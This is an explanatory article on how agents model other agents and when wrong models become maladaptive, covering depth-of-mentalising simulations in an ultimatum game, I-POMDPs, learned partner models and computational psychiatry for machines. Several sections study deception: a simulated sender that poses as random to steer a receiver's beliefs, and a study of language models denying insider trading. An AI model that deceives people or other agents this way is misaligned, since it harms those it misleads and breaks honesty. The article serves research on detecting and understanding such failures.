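# Maladaptive behaviour in machines with wrong models of other agents

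## How a learning agent models other agents

An agent model is what one agent, a person or a program, assumes or has learned about how another agent chooses its actions. People use such models constantly. Suppose you wave to a friend in the street and the friend does not wave back. You may conclude that your friend did not see you, that your friend saw you and ignored you, or that your friend followed you to that street, planning to upset you by pretending not to see you. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation study of suspicion with this example, in which the friend really had not seen you. All three conclusions explain the missing wave, but they differ in how much thinking about you they attribute to the friend. Someone who believes in the plot will treat the friend very differently from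 someone who assumes the friend was looking elsewhere.

When a program negotiates, plays poker, tutors students or drives among other cars, what it gains from an action depends partly on what others do. In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) define a model of another agent as a function that takes in part of the interaction history and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its goals or its general class of behaviour. A program's behaviour is maladaptive when the program reasons correctly from a wrong model and gains less than it would have with a correct one.

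### Reward, policy, belief and best response

The vocabulary comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action and tries to maximise the total over the whole interaction, usually counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, or the probability of each action. Its belief is a set of probabilities over whatever it cannot observe directly. When the agent deals with another agent, the most important hidden quantity is the other agent's type, which is everything that determines that agent's behaviour, such as its goals and its own beliefs.

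A best response is the policy that would earn the most reward on average if the agent's belief about the others were correct, whether or not it is. If you are convinced that a shopkeeper never lowers a price, your best response is to pay the labelled price, and you will keep paying it in a shop where everyone else haggles.

### The iterated ultimatum game

Alon and colleagues had pairs of simulated agents play 12 rounds of a bargaining game, with the same partner throughout. In each round, one agent, the sender, receives an endowment of 1 and offers a share of it to the other, the receiver. If the receiver accepts, they divide the endowment as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. A receiver who cared only about the money in the current round would accept any offer above zero, but refusing can be worthwhile over 12 rounds because it may lead the sender to offer more later.

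Every agent except one very simple sender has a threshold, the smallest amount it is willing to take. When the receiver accepts an offer a, a sender with threshold η gains 1 − a − η, and a receiver with threshold η gains a − η. If the receiver refuses, both gain 0. The sender's threshold is 0.1 or 0.5, and the receiver's is 0 or 0.35. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 therefore loses if it gives away more than half, while one with a threshold of 0.1 can offer up to 0.9 without losing.

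Two kinds of sender have no model of the receiver. The random sender makes every possible offer with equal probability and ignores the reply. The threshold sender uses the reply to narrow the range of offers it will consider, which starts as 0 to 1. An accepted offer becomes the new top of the range, and a refused offer becomes the new bottom. Within the range, the sender considers only its gain from the current round, so it favours the lowest offer. Alon and colleagues say that it offers less after an acceptance and more after a refusal, although their formulas, read literally, also let it repeat an offer. The top of the range never rises, so once the receiver has accepted an offer, it can expect nothing higher from a threshold sender in the remaining rounds.

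*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same game. Offers come in steps of 0.1. Once the receiver accepts an offer, the threshold sender stops searching and repeats that offer until the game ends.

### Working out a partner's type

A receiver who cannot see what kind of sender it faces has to infer this from the offers. Bayes' rule gives the update:

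b′(θ) = P(a | h, θ) · b(θ) / Σ P(a | h, φ) · b(φ)

Here θ is one possible type of sender, b(θ) is the probability the receiver gave that type before the latest offer, and b′(θ) is the probability afterwards. The offer is a, and h is the history of offers and replies before it. P(a | h, θ) is the probability that a sender of type θ would make offer a after history h. The sum in the denominator runs over every type φ that the receiver considers, and only makes the new probabilities add up to one. The update shifts probability towards the types that were more likely to make the offer. If the receiver initially gives a type zero probability, no offer can raise it.

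To apply the rule, the receiver needs some account of how a sender of each type turns its preferences into offers. The simulations use the softmax rule:

P(a | h) = exp(Q(a, h) / τ) / Σ exp(Q(c, h) / τ)

Q(a, h) is the reward the agent expects from action a after history h, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the actions c open to the agent. The softmax temperature τ sets how randomly the agent chooses. If an agent has two actions, worth 0.5 and 0.4, it picks the better one about 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 73% at 0.1, and more than 99.99% at 0.01. Alon and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01 in their main simulations, and the agents know its value.

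A small example combines the two rules. Suppose the receiver considers three types, a random sender and threshold senders at 0.1 and 0.5, and gives each a probability of one third. Offers come in tenths, so the random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11. At a temperature of 0.01, a threshold sender opens with an offer of 0 more than 99.9% of the time. This is true for any threshold, because the threshold lowers the value of every offer by the same amount and cancels out. If the first offer is 0, the probability of a random sender falls from 0.33 to about 0.04, and the two threshold types share the rest equally. If the first offer is 0.3, the probability of a random sender rises to almost 1.

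The same calculation gives a very different result at a temperature of 1, because threshold senders then behave almost as erratically as the random one. An opening offer of 0.3 lowers the probability that the sender is random only from 0.33 to 0.30. How much the receiver can learn from an action depends on how consistently its partner acts on its preferences, so the receiver has to make an assumption about that consistency before it can learn anything.

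### Beliefs about beliefs

So far the receiver has treated the sender as a mechanism with hidden settings, but a real sender may be watching the receiver and forming beliefs of its own. The simulations handle that case with the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), a framework that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) describe in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, first published in 2005.

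It extends the POMDP, an older framework for a single agent. In the game used to illustrate a POMDP, an agent faces two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which has a tiger behind it, gives a penalty of 100. The agent can open a door or listen, with a penalty of 1 for listening, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. Its belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is behind the left door. When only one move remains, opening a door is better than listening only if the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is.

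In the two-player version of the game, a second player can also listen or open doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever anyone opens one. An ordinary POMDP agent treats the other player as noise. It assumes that each door has a 0.1 probability of opening by itself on every turn, however long the game lasts. An I-POMDP agent models the other player, including what that player believes about the tiger. In one worked case, with two steps left, it predicts that the other player will listen with probability 0.966, open the left door with probability 0.009 and open the right door with probability 0.025. The POMDP agent still assumes a 0.8 probability that neither door opens and 0.1 for each door. The sharper prediction lets the I-POMDP agent plan better, which raises its expected reward.

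Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow two kinds of model of another agent. A subintentional model links the agent's observations to its actions without ascribing any reasoning to it; the crudest gives every action the same probability. An intentional model ascribes beliefs, preferences and rational choice to the agent. They also assume that agents can neither see nor directly alter one another's models, so one agent can change what another believes only by doing something the other can observe. Agents deceive one another this way in the ultimatum game.

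If each agent models the other, their beliefs can nest without end, and no program can compute infinitely nested beliefs exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. The amount of computation still grows quickly, because an agent with M candidate models at each of l levels has to solve on the order of M^l single-agent planning problems.

### The ladder of depths

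Alon and colleagues use a strict version of this scheme and number its levels by depth of mentalising (DoM), which is how many layers of "I think that you think" an agent uses. In their game, senders have odd depths and receivers have even ones.

The random and threshold senders are DoM(–1), meaning that they do not model the receiver as an agent. The threshold sender responds to refusals, but it treats them as events in its environment.

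A DoM(0) receiver models the sender as DoM(–1). It holds a belief over the three sender types, predicts how each would react to a refusal, and plans accordingly. It cannot represent a sender who has beliefs about the receiver, so it must attribute every offer to a simple fixed rule. In the street example, the equivalent is concluding that your friend did not see you.

A DoM(1) sender models the receiver as DoM(0). It represents both the receiver's threshold and the receiver's current beliefs about the sender. Because both agents start from the same flat probabilities and see every offer and reply, the sender can calculate those beliefs exactly and choose offers to influence them. It cannot represent a receiver who expects it to do this. In the example of the friend who didn't wave, the corresponding idea is that they saw you, had you in mind, and decided not to wave.

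A DoM(2) receiver models the sender as DoM(1), so it can represent a sender who makes offers in order to mislead. It also still considers the possibility of a random sender, because a DoM(1) sender may imitate one. It cannot represent its actual partner as a threshold sender, even though it contains a model of threshold senders. In its model, the sender imagines a receiver, and only that imagined receiver considers threshold senders a possibility.

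An agent that models other agents to a finite depth cannot represent a partner that models to the same depth or deeper. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi attribute this limit to self-reference. A complete model of an equally sophisticated partner would have to include that partner's model of the agent itself. This difficulty resembles the halting problem, which no program can solve for all programs. The agent may therefore fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

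The limit on modelling simpler partners is a design choice. In the original I-POMDP, an agent can consider models at every level below its own. (Its levels start at 0, which corresponds roughly to DoM(–1).) In the strict hierarchy that Alon and colleagues use, an agent considers only partners exactly one level below it, with the random sender as the exception. A deep agent in the original framework could at least consider that its partner might be simple, so the losses they report for overly deep agents depend partly on how they designed the hierarchy.

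### Explicit and implicit models

All these agents have explicit models. A programmer has written down the candidate types, and an observer can read the agent's belief at any moment. Albrecht and Stone call the method type-based reasoning and say its main advantage is speed. If the list includes the true type, or one sufficiently similar, the belief can settle on it after a few observations, whereas an agent that reconstructs a partner's policy from scratch may need a great many. The types may come from an expert, from earlier partners or from recorded data. Every such model also rests on assumptions about whether the partner chooses with any randomness, whether its behaviour changes over time, and which past events it responds to. For example, an agent that assumes its partner never acts randomly cannot account for a partner that makes mistakes.

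A neural network can instead learn the contents of a model from data. In an early example, *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) trained a network called ToMnet to predict what agents in small grid worlds would do next from their past behaviour. Training on many agents encoded what they had in common in the network's weights, which serve as a prior belief about any new agent. A separate part of the network condensed observations of a particular agent into a short list of numbers, which serves as the updated belief about that agent.

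In the simplest experiment, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. The researchers created some populations in which nearly every agent favoured one move and others in which agents mixed their moves far more. They trained each ToMnet on 1,000 agents from a single population. Its predictions came close to the best that Bayes' rule allows for new agents from that population, but were worse for agents from other populations. A network trained on both extremes learned to allow for both. ToMnet only observes and receives no reward, so these experiments measure the size of its prediction errors but not how much reward an agent would lose by acting on them.

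ToMnet still has components designed to model others. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network without such components would learn to model its partners anyway. Their agent was a recurrent network, which carries memory from one moment to the next. It played Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks make soup in a shared kitchen, and its only lasting reward was for delivered soup. Partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served, and the agent could decide which of these jobs its partner did.

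The researchers then used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal state. At the start of an episode, the probes could extract no information about the partner. As the two cooks worked together, the probes predicted the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory more accurately. When the researchers took away the agent's control over who did which job, its memory contained much less information about the partner, even less than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner.

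That last comparison also shows that probes can find information in a network that does little to improve its policy. The speed of new partners could be decoded from the agent with a single training partner, yet that agent delivered less soup with those partners. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. Partners of the agent with varied training spent more of their time on the job they were faster at. When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths, the agent reassigned the jobs and soup production recovered. In a harder variant, where the agent could not see its partner, an agent trained with varied partners still averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for an agent with a single training partner and 1.08 for a network without memory.

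The knowledge is limited to how quickly or how reliably a partner cooks in one game. The experiments don't test whether such a network would form beliefs about its partner's beliefs, but they do show that an agent can have a model of its partners that nobody programmed. An implicit model like this has no list of partner types that an engineer could inspect or extend, and its contents depend on which partners the agent trained with and what the training rewarded.

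### How a model can be wrong

An agent's model of a partner may be too shallow, as when a DoM(0) receiver meets a sender who picks offers to steer its belief. It may also be too deep, attributing more strategy to the partner than the partner has. Alon and colleagues call this over-mentalising, and inferring a plot from a missing wave is an example. The set of types the agent considers may also lack the true one. The model is then misspecified, and Bayes' rule can only move probability among wrong types.

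A learned model may be based on unrepresentative partners, as when a ToMnet trained on one population meets another. An agent may also be wrong about how rational its partner is. For example, a receiver that assumes a temperature of 0.01 will be almost certain that a sender is random after a single opening offer of 0.3, even if the offer came from a threshold sender that chooses more erratically than the receiver assumes.

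## What counts as maladaptive behaviour in a machine

A wrong model of a partner may do an agent no harm. If a receiver overestimates how much a sender will give but would have refused the same offers anyway, its mistake makes no difference. An agent can also do badly for reasons unrelated to its partner, such as a poorly chosen reward. An observer therefore has to trace a loss to the agent's model before calling its behaviour maladaptive. The idea of studying machines this way comes from computational psychiatry, which explains mental disorders through the decision problems a mind has to solve.

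### Computational psychiatry for machines

In *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, Schulz and Dayan (2020) proposed extending computational psychiatry to artificial agents. People make choices in a changing world they only partly know, and no brain can work out the best choice over the long run. They rely on approximations and rules of thumb, each of which fails in some circumstances. Schulz and Dayan argue that these difficulties come from the decision problem, not from biology, so a sufficiently complex machine in the same world will face them too. They limit their argument to bad decisions and leave out emotions, because researchers still disagree about the status of emotions even in animals.

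A failure can arise at any of the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced. The computational level concerns the task, including what the agent values and what it assumes about its surroundings. The algorithmic level concerns the method it uses to look for a solution, and the implementational level concerns the physical machinery, whether neurons or chips. An agent that pursues a harmful goal flawlessly has a fault at the computational level. An agent with a sensible goal may still have a fault at the algorithmic level if its method adapts too slowly. A model-free agent, for example, learns the value of each action directly from past rewards, without a model of its environment, and may keep repeating an action that no longer brings a reward. The levels can also interact, as when addictive drugs act on the brain's machinery and so distort what a person values.

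Schulz and Dayan admit several differences from human psychiatry. Machines do not get tired, bored or old, and they are much faster and have much more memory. But damage to a few components disables them more easily than it disables a brain, and they often cope badly with events outside the range they have met before. Cautious control algorithms, for instance, act less as their uncertainty rises. If it rises far enough, they stop acting and then learn nothing that could reduce it. Machines also make mistakes faster and on a larger scale than people do. Few programs in 2020 had anything like human social abilities, such as theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and want. Schulz and Dayan warned that machines without these abilities might treat people in ways that would look like a personality disorder in a human.

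They imagine a diagnostic manual for computers, modelled on the standard American catalogue of mental disorders. They announce criteria for a psychiatric symptom in a computer but never list them. The closest they come is to describe dysfunction in people as behaviour that is "extreme relative to societal norms" and that persists despite evidence of the damage it does. Persistence is easy to look for in a machine, but extremity is harder to judge because a new kind of program has no healthy population to compare it with, and a whole generation of similar programs could share the same fault.

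Schulz and Dayan organise their suggestions for treatment by Marr's levels. A designer can try to change what the agent values, although reward functions often have unintended effects. Assumptions that the agent learned from data are easier to change, because new experience can revise them. Providing that experience is especially important for reinforcement learning agents, which choose much of their own experience and may avoid whatever would correct them. At the algorithmic level, the designer can reset the numbers that control how fast the agent adapts or how much it explores. Schulz and Dayan also speculate about a machine counterpart to drugs, which might loosen a rigid habit by boosting the processing of rewards.

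They call it "a fool's errand" to reprogram the millions of weights in a neural network directly. Researchers have since found cruder ways to intervene. One is the steering vector, a fixed change to a model's internal activity that shifts its answers, which Schulz and Scheuber describe in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026). (The first author there is Marc-André Schulz. Dayan's co-author was Eric Schulz.)

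### Where a wrong agent model fits

*Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* (Huys, Guitart-Masip and colleagues, 2015), which Dayan co-wrote, traces decision failures in people to abnormalities in "the framing of problems or tasks", in "the mechanisms of cognition used to solve the tasks", or in "the historical data available from the environment". Schulz and Dayan later called these the wrong problem, the wrong solution and the wrong environment.

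An agent solves the wrong problem when it plans well for a task other than the one it faces. Most of Schulz and Dayan's examples involve a bad goal, such as the thought experiment of an AI that turns the earth into paperclip factories because its only goal is to make paperclips. A false belief about a partner can have the same effect. For example, a receiver that mistakes a simple sender for a schemer may plan very well for a scheming sender instead of the simple one it faces.

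Wrong solutions arise because exact calculation takes too much computation. People stop thinking early to save time, which biases their conclusions, and artificial agents have to take shortcuts too. When a programmer limits how many layers of belief an agent can represent, any misreading of a more sophisticated partner is at least partly an error of this kind.

An agent in the wrong environment applies lessons that were right elsewhere. Schulz and Dayan describe an experiment in which a cup of food moved away from chicks at twice their speed when they approached it, and came towards them when they retreated. Approaching food works almost everywhere, but it failed here. Schulz and Dayan also imagine a child who learns in an unstable home that promised rewards never arrive, then moves to a stable one. If the child always takes the immediate reward, they may never discover that promised rewards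 now arrive. An agent that learned about partners from an unrepresentative group is in a similar position.

A wrong agent model can therefore belong to any of the three classes, depending on how the agent came to have it. Alon, Dayan and colleagues cite the 2015 classification to explain how flawless Bayesian inference can end badly when an agent is confused about its decision problem or is in an unfortunate environment, and they describe their results as relevant to maladaptive behaviour in machines. In their account, harm comes from the combination of the agent's beliefs, its situation and how it represents its partner, rather than from any depth of mentalising in itself. A depth that protects a receiver from a deceptive sender can therefore lose it money with a simple sender. Schulz and Dayan had in mind a machine that fails socially because it has too little theory of mind, and Alon and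 colleagues add the case of over-mentalising.

### Comparing earnings

The classification sorts failures by their origin, but it doesn't show whether a particular loss came from the agent's model of its partner. For that, one can measure the gap in earnings between the present model and a correct one, with the agent's goals and computing power unchanged:

L = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the partner's actual type, and V is the average total reward a policy earns with this partner, measured by the agent's own reward function. The agent derives the policy π from its present model and would derive π* from a correct one. The behaviour is maladaptive if π is a reasonable response to the agent's model and L is above zero.

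Suppose a program buys a part that is worth 120 to it, and the labelled price is 100. Paying that price immediately earns it 20. It can instead ask for a discount, which takes time worth 2. The shopkeeper agrees to a price of 80 in 60% of cases and otherwise insists on 100, so asking earns 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 − 2, or 30 on average. But the program's model predicts that this shopkeeper never lowers a price, so the program expects only 18 from asking and pays the labelled price. Its reasoning is sound given that model, but because the model is wrong, it loses an average of 10 per purchase.

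Three small changes to the story produce failures with other causes. If the owner rewards the program only for finishing quickly, it will pay 100 however accurate its model of the shopkeeper is. The owner loses money, but the program loses no reward, so L is zero and the fault lies in the reward function. If the program has a correct model of the shopkeeper's haggling but plans only one step ahead, it counts the cost of asking but not the discount that may follow. The fault then lies in its planning. If the program has the correct odds, asks and is refused, it ends up with 18 where it could have had 20. This is bad luck, because the policy was still the best available and will average 30 over many purchases.

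Computational psychiatry routinely separates goals from predictions in this way. *The computational psychiatry of reward* lists an adaptive utility function and accurate predictions of each decision's consequences among the requirements for choosing well. The test keeps the utility function fixed and corrects only the predictions that concern the partner.

Any behaviour is optimal under some combination of prior beliefs and goals, as the review *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* points out. An observer who can choose both freely can justify anything, so asking whether behaviour looks rational is not enough to tell whether it is maladaptive. *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* uses the term "Bayes Optimal Pathology" for harmful behaviour that results from sound inference from a bad starting belief. To show that a belief is harmful, one needs independent knowledge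 of the agent's goals and of its partner. The programmers of a simulation have both. A language model deployed in a company usually receives no running reward, so an experimenter must substitute a score on the assigned task, and the result depends on how well that score fits the task.

The comparison also has to replay the whole interaction rather than rescore the old game, because a better model leads the agent to act differently and the partner will respond to the new actions. If the agent always finds the exact best response and the partner's way of responding stays the same, L can't be negative. L can be negative with a rougher planner, because an error in the model sometimes cancels an error in the planning.

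The condition of equal computing power is harder to apply. A DoM(0) receiver cannot represent a DoM(1) sender, and a receiver that could would need more computation. Either a wrong model or a lack of computing power could therefore explain the DoM(0) receiver's losses. An experimenter can separate these explanations by giving the receiver a table of the sender's replies to every possible course of play, without changing the receiver's planner. If the receiver then earns more, the missing knowledge caused its losses. The problem is smaller for an agent that reasons too deeply about a simple partner, because the correct model needs less computation than the wrong one.

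Machines have a practical advantage as subjects for such a test. Schulz and Scheuber point out that researchers can copy a trained machine exactly and let only one copy go through a particular history. An experimenter can likewise correct the partner model in one copy and leave the other alone. This is simple if the model is explicit. If it is implicit in a neural network, the experimenter could instead train one copy further with the partner it is about to meet. But the extra training may also improve other skills, in which case the difference in earnings overstates the loss caused by the wrong model.

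### Other lists that include the failure

Researchers who study language models have also begun to treat wrong models of others as a separate problem. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) distinguishes deciding whether to reason about other minds from choosing how deeply to do so. An agent can recognise that a situation calls for such reasoning and still reason at the wrong depth, which the paper calls "maladaptive DoM" (depth of mentalizing). It may miss another agent's malicious intent if it reasons too shallowly, or see harm where there is none if it reasons too deeply in a cooperative task.

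*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) is written for organisations that run several language-model agents under common control. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it carry out tasks. The paper lists "deficient theory of mind" as one of six ways such systems fail, and defines it as a failure to make correct assumptions about another agent's knowledge, goals or behaviour. It adds that a language model's theory of mind may be unstable, because the model processes its memories of another agent anew in each interaction and may rely on memorised patterns of conversation rather than on a model of that agent.

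In one invented example, a retailer uses three agents. One forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro games consoles and tells the other two. The inventory agent orders huge quantities, assuming prices will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises prices by 250%. Demand collapses as the shipments arrive. The inventory agent's behaviour is maladaptive by the earnings test, because it had a wrong model of the pricing agent and a correct one would have led it to order less. Whether the pricing agent's behaviour is maladaptive depends on its reward. If it earns reward for the margin on each console, whether or not anyone buys one, it has done nothing against its own interests, and the fault lies in the reward the company chose.

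Another entry on the list, mixed motive dynamics, covers agents whose assigned goals conflict. Reid and colleagues give the example of one agent assigned to keep shelves full and another assigned to keep little money tied up in stock. They would obstruct each other even if each could predict the other perfectly. A third entry, communication failure, is harder to separate from having a wrong model of another agent. In the example, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A public relations agent takes the word to mean that the substation is repaired and invites residents to use power normally, which causes a second blackout. One could equally say that the public relations agent had a wrong model of what the other agent meant.

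An agent's decisions depend on its whole history with the other agents, so Reid and colleagues recommend testing with long simulated interactions rather than single prompts, followed by isolated trials and small pilot programmes. They do not measure how often deficient theory of mind occurs or how much harm it does. They also concentrate on agents that are not capable enough, so their list omits agents that attribute too much strategy to a colleague.

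*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) attempts to map disorders in machines through experiments. It uses appraisals, the evaluations of events that some theories place behind emotions, as adjustable settings. The researchers set these to pathological values and compare the resulting behaviour with clinical tests. In a 2024 predecessor, Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed induced behaviour they called anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder by altering an agent's reward, but they attached the labels afterwards and reported single runs in one small grid world. Such studies show that researchers can produce disorder-like behaviour on purpose, but not how often it arises by itself. Also, correcting an agent's model of its partner would not cure a disorder that comes from an altered reward.

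### The dispute over psychiatric terms

Words such as "anxious" or "paranoid" may suggest that a machine has an inner life, or that its behaviour has the same cause as a patient's. Schulz and Scheuber object to the second suggestion. They discuss a 2025 experiment in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, rose into the high-anxiety range after the model read an account of a traumatic event, and fell partway back after a relaxation text. But a language model learns to continue human writing, which includes textbooks, questionnaires and reports by patients, so it could give the expected answers without any process that resembles anxiety.

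Schulz and Scheuber examined this possibility by asking three language models from other developers to predict what a person would score after reading the same texts. The models predicted the rise and the fall, including the size of each. GPT-4 could have given the same answers with or without an anxiety-like state, so the experiment can't show whether it had one.

They propose that a machine can serve as evidence about a human disorder only if a study establishes three things: that the machine's history caused the change, that only a process shared with people explains it, and that the change fits one theory of the human process better than its rivals. Of the 43 studies they audited, 31 applied psychiatric terms to machines. Eleven fully met the requirement about cause. No study of a machine trained on text ran a test that ruled out imitation of the text. Only three studies compared rival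 theories, and their results were inconclusive. None met all three requirements. The audit includes one of the researchers' own studies. Language models coded the studies, but a second model from another developer agreed with the first on the overall classification of 41 studies.

Defenders of the vocabulary can answer that it describes decisions and implies nothing about experience. Schulz and Dayan leave feelings out of their argument, and Reid and colleagues state that words such as "planning" refer to outputs that people would associate with planning, not to a humanlike mind. This answer holds if the terms only describe how a decision went wrong, and "maladaptive" requires only a comparison of rewards. But Schulz and Dayan also hope that psychiatrists can learn about patients from failures in machines, and a resemblance between the failures is not enough for that.

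The objection about imitation applies less to the simulations by Alon and colleagues, because their agents never read any text and the cause of their suspicion is visible in the program. However, the programmers set the depth of mentalising, so the simulations can show that excessive depth is enough to produce false suspicion in these agents, but not that paranoid people reason too deeply. A failure to produce false suspicion would still have counted against the theory. To test the claim about people, Alon and colleagues propose having them play the ultimatum game against computerised senders that mentalise at different depths. They predict that people with strong paranoid tendencies will treat simple senders as strategic, but will do as well as anyone else against deceptive senders.

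## How agents with shallow models are exploited

A DoM(0) receiver does well against the senders it can model. At a temperature of 0.01, it can usually identify a threshold sender from the opening offer. It then keeps refusing low offers to push them up. In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, a receiver with a threshold of 0 holds out for an offer of 0.5, which takes about six rounds. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver accepts any offer above its threshold. The receiver chooses the best response to the kind of sender it believes it faces, so a sender that can make itself seem random can get the receiver to stop refusing.

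### Posing as a random sender

The DoM(1) sender calculates how each possible offer would change the receiver's belief, how the receiver would reply, and what would happen in later rounds. It finds that it earns most by posing as a random sender. At a temperature of 0.01, it opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, which a threshold sender would almost never make. Once the receiver believes it is a random sender, it repeats the smallest offer that the receiver will accept.

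One can work out the effect of the first offer with Bayes' rule. Take the earlier example with 11 possible offers and three equally probable types, but with a temperature of 0.1. A random sender offers 0.4 with probability 1/11, or 0.091. By the softmax rule, a threshold sender offers it with probability

exp(−0.4/0.1) / Σ exp(−c/0.1) = 0.0183 / 1.582 = 0.0116

where c runs over the 11 offers. If the sender does offer 0.4, the receiver's belief in a random sender becomes

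b′(random) = 0.091 / (0.091 + 0.0116 + 0.0116) ≈ 0.80

The same calculation for other opening offers gives these beliefs:

| First offer | Belief in a random sender at temperature 0.1 | Belief in a random sender at temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | above 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | above 0.999 |

At a temperature of 0.01, an offer of 0.1 is enough to mislead the receiver almost completely. At a temperature of 0.1, threshold senders offer 0.1 fairly often, so that offer is evidence that the sender isn't random, and the deceiver has to open with 0.3 or 0.4 instead. The deceiver has to offer more to create the same false belief when honest senders are more erratic. At a temperature of 1, the receiver in the simulations still mistakes the DoM(1) sender for a random one, but with less certainty.

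The sender loses little by making the opening offer. Suppose a sender with a threshold of 0.1 offers 0.4 once and 0.1 in the other 11 rounds, and the receiver accepts everything. The sender gains 9.3 in total and the receiver 1.5. If the sender had instead behaved like a threshold sender, and the receiver had refused five offers and then accepted 0.5 in each of the remaining seven rounds, the sender would have gained 2.8 and the receiver 3.5.

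In the version with offers in tenths, the sudden drop from 0.4 to 0.1 makes the receiver less suspicious. Under a literal reading of that version's rules, a threshold sender never changes an accepted offer, so the drop makes the receiver certain that the sender is random. If the sender had stayed at 0.4, the receiver's belief that the sender is random would have fallen from 0.80 to about 0.26.

### Why the receiver does not notice

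A random sender makes each of the 11 offers with equal probability in every round, so it produces any particular sequence of 12 offers with probability (1/11)^12, or about 3 in 10 trillion. It is therefore as likely to offer 0.4 once and then 0.1 eleven times as it is to make any particular sequence of 12 offers scattered between 0 and 1.

A person would probably find 11 identical offers suspicious. The chance that a random sender makes the same offer, whichever it is, 11 times in a row is about 1 in 26 billion. The receiver never calculates this, because Bayes' rule only compares how well the listed types explain the exact sequence, not whether any of them explains it well. The receiver can't detect the problem from its low earnings either, because a random sender could have made the same low offers by chance. The ℵ-mechanism adds checks of this kind to detect when a partner's behaviour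 fits none of the types an agent can model.

The deception also depends on the receiver's model including a random sender, which nobody can influence, and treating it as fairly probable from the start. If the receiver had begun with a probability of only 0.02 for a random sender and 0.49 for each threshold sender, an opening offer of 0.4 at a temperature of 0.1 would have raised its belief in a random sender to just 0.14. It would have kept treating its partner as someone who responds to refusals.

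In the simulations, the sender knows the receiver's list of types, starting probabilities and temperature. Alon and colleagues class this as white-box deception, in which the deceiver knows how the victim makes its decisions. A black-box deceiver has to learn how the victim responds over many interactions, which may annoy the victim into changing its behaviour. The simulated losses therefore come from an unusually well-informed opponent.

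On average, the sender keeps about 40% more than the receiver expects if its threshold is 0.1, and about 70% more if its threshold is 0.5. A receiver that is sure it faces a random sender and accepts every offer expects to get about half the endowment per round. If the percentages are relative to that expectation, the sender keeps roughly 70% of the endowment at the lower threshold and 85% at the higher one.

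### Deceptive policies and regret

Alon and colleagues define a deceptive policy as one that knowingly gives the other agent a false belief. An agent that only wants reward will choose such a policy, π†, only if no other policy is worth more to it:

V(π†) ≥ V(π) for every policy π

V is the total reward that the deceiver expects, given its belief about the victim. The second condition concerns the victim's belief. There must be a set of rounds in which the victim considers some wrong type θ* at least as likely as the deceiver's true type θ†:

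P(θ* | h) ≥ P(θ† | h)

Here h is the history up to that round. A DoM(0) receiver has no type for a DoM(1) sender, so the second condition would hold against any DoM(1) sender, honest or not. In the ultimatum game, Alon and colleagues therefore compare the probability of a random sender with the probability of a sender with either threshold. By this comparison, the receiver's belief is false in all 12 rounds. They also require that the false belief lead the victim to act in the deceiver's favour.

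The word "knowingly" in the definition excludes a sender that misleads by accident. An offer changes the receiver's belief, which changes its policy and therefore its next reply, and this affects the sender's later reward. The DoM(1) sender accounts for these effects when it plans. If the receiver's replies did not depend on its belief, the sender would have no reason to open generously.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. A model that has traded shares on inside information protects its gains by denying it, while a model that has not traded gains nothing by falsely admitting that it did. If a model prefers the false answer only in the first case, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading the user contributes to its preference. A model that prefers the false answer in both cases may do so for some unrelated reason.

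To measure the harm to the victim, Alon and colleagues use regret, a term from decision theory for the gap between what an agent's choice earned and what a better-informed choice would have earned. They compare the victim with an agent two levels deeper, which could see through the deception:

Regret = E[u | the victim's policy] − E[u | the deeper agent's policy]

Here u is the victim's reward in one round and E is the expected value. For a DoM(0) receiver, the deeper agent is a DoM(2) receiver. A negative number means the victim lost by being shallow, though most textbooks give regret the opposite sign.

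The victim cannot calculate its regret, because it cannot work out what the deeper agent would have done. Alon and colleagues therefore approximate regret by subtracting the reward the victim expected from the reward it received. The figures of 40% and 70% use the same comparison, so they measure how far the receiver's reward fell short of its expectation, not the loss that a correct model would have prevented. If the receiver expects 0.5 and gets 0.1, the approximation gives −0.4. But the sender never has to offer more than 0.4, even to a DoM(2) receiver. If the deceived receiver could have got that much, its loss from having a wrong model would have been 0.3.

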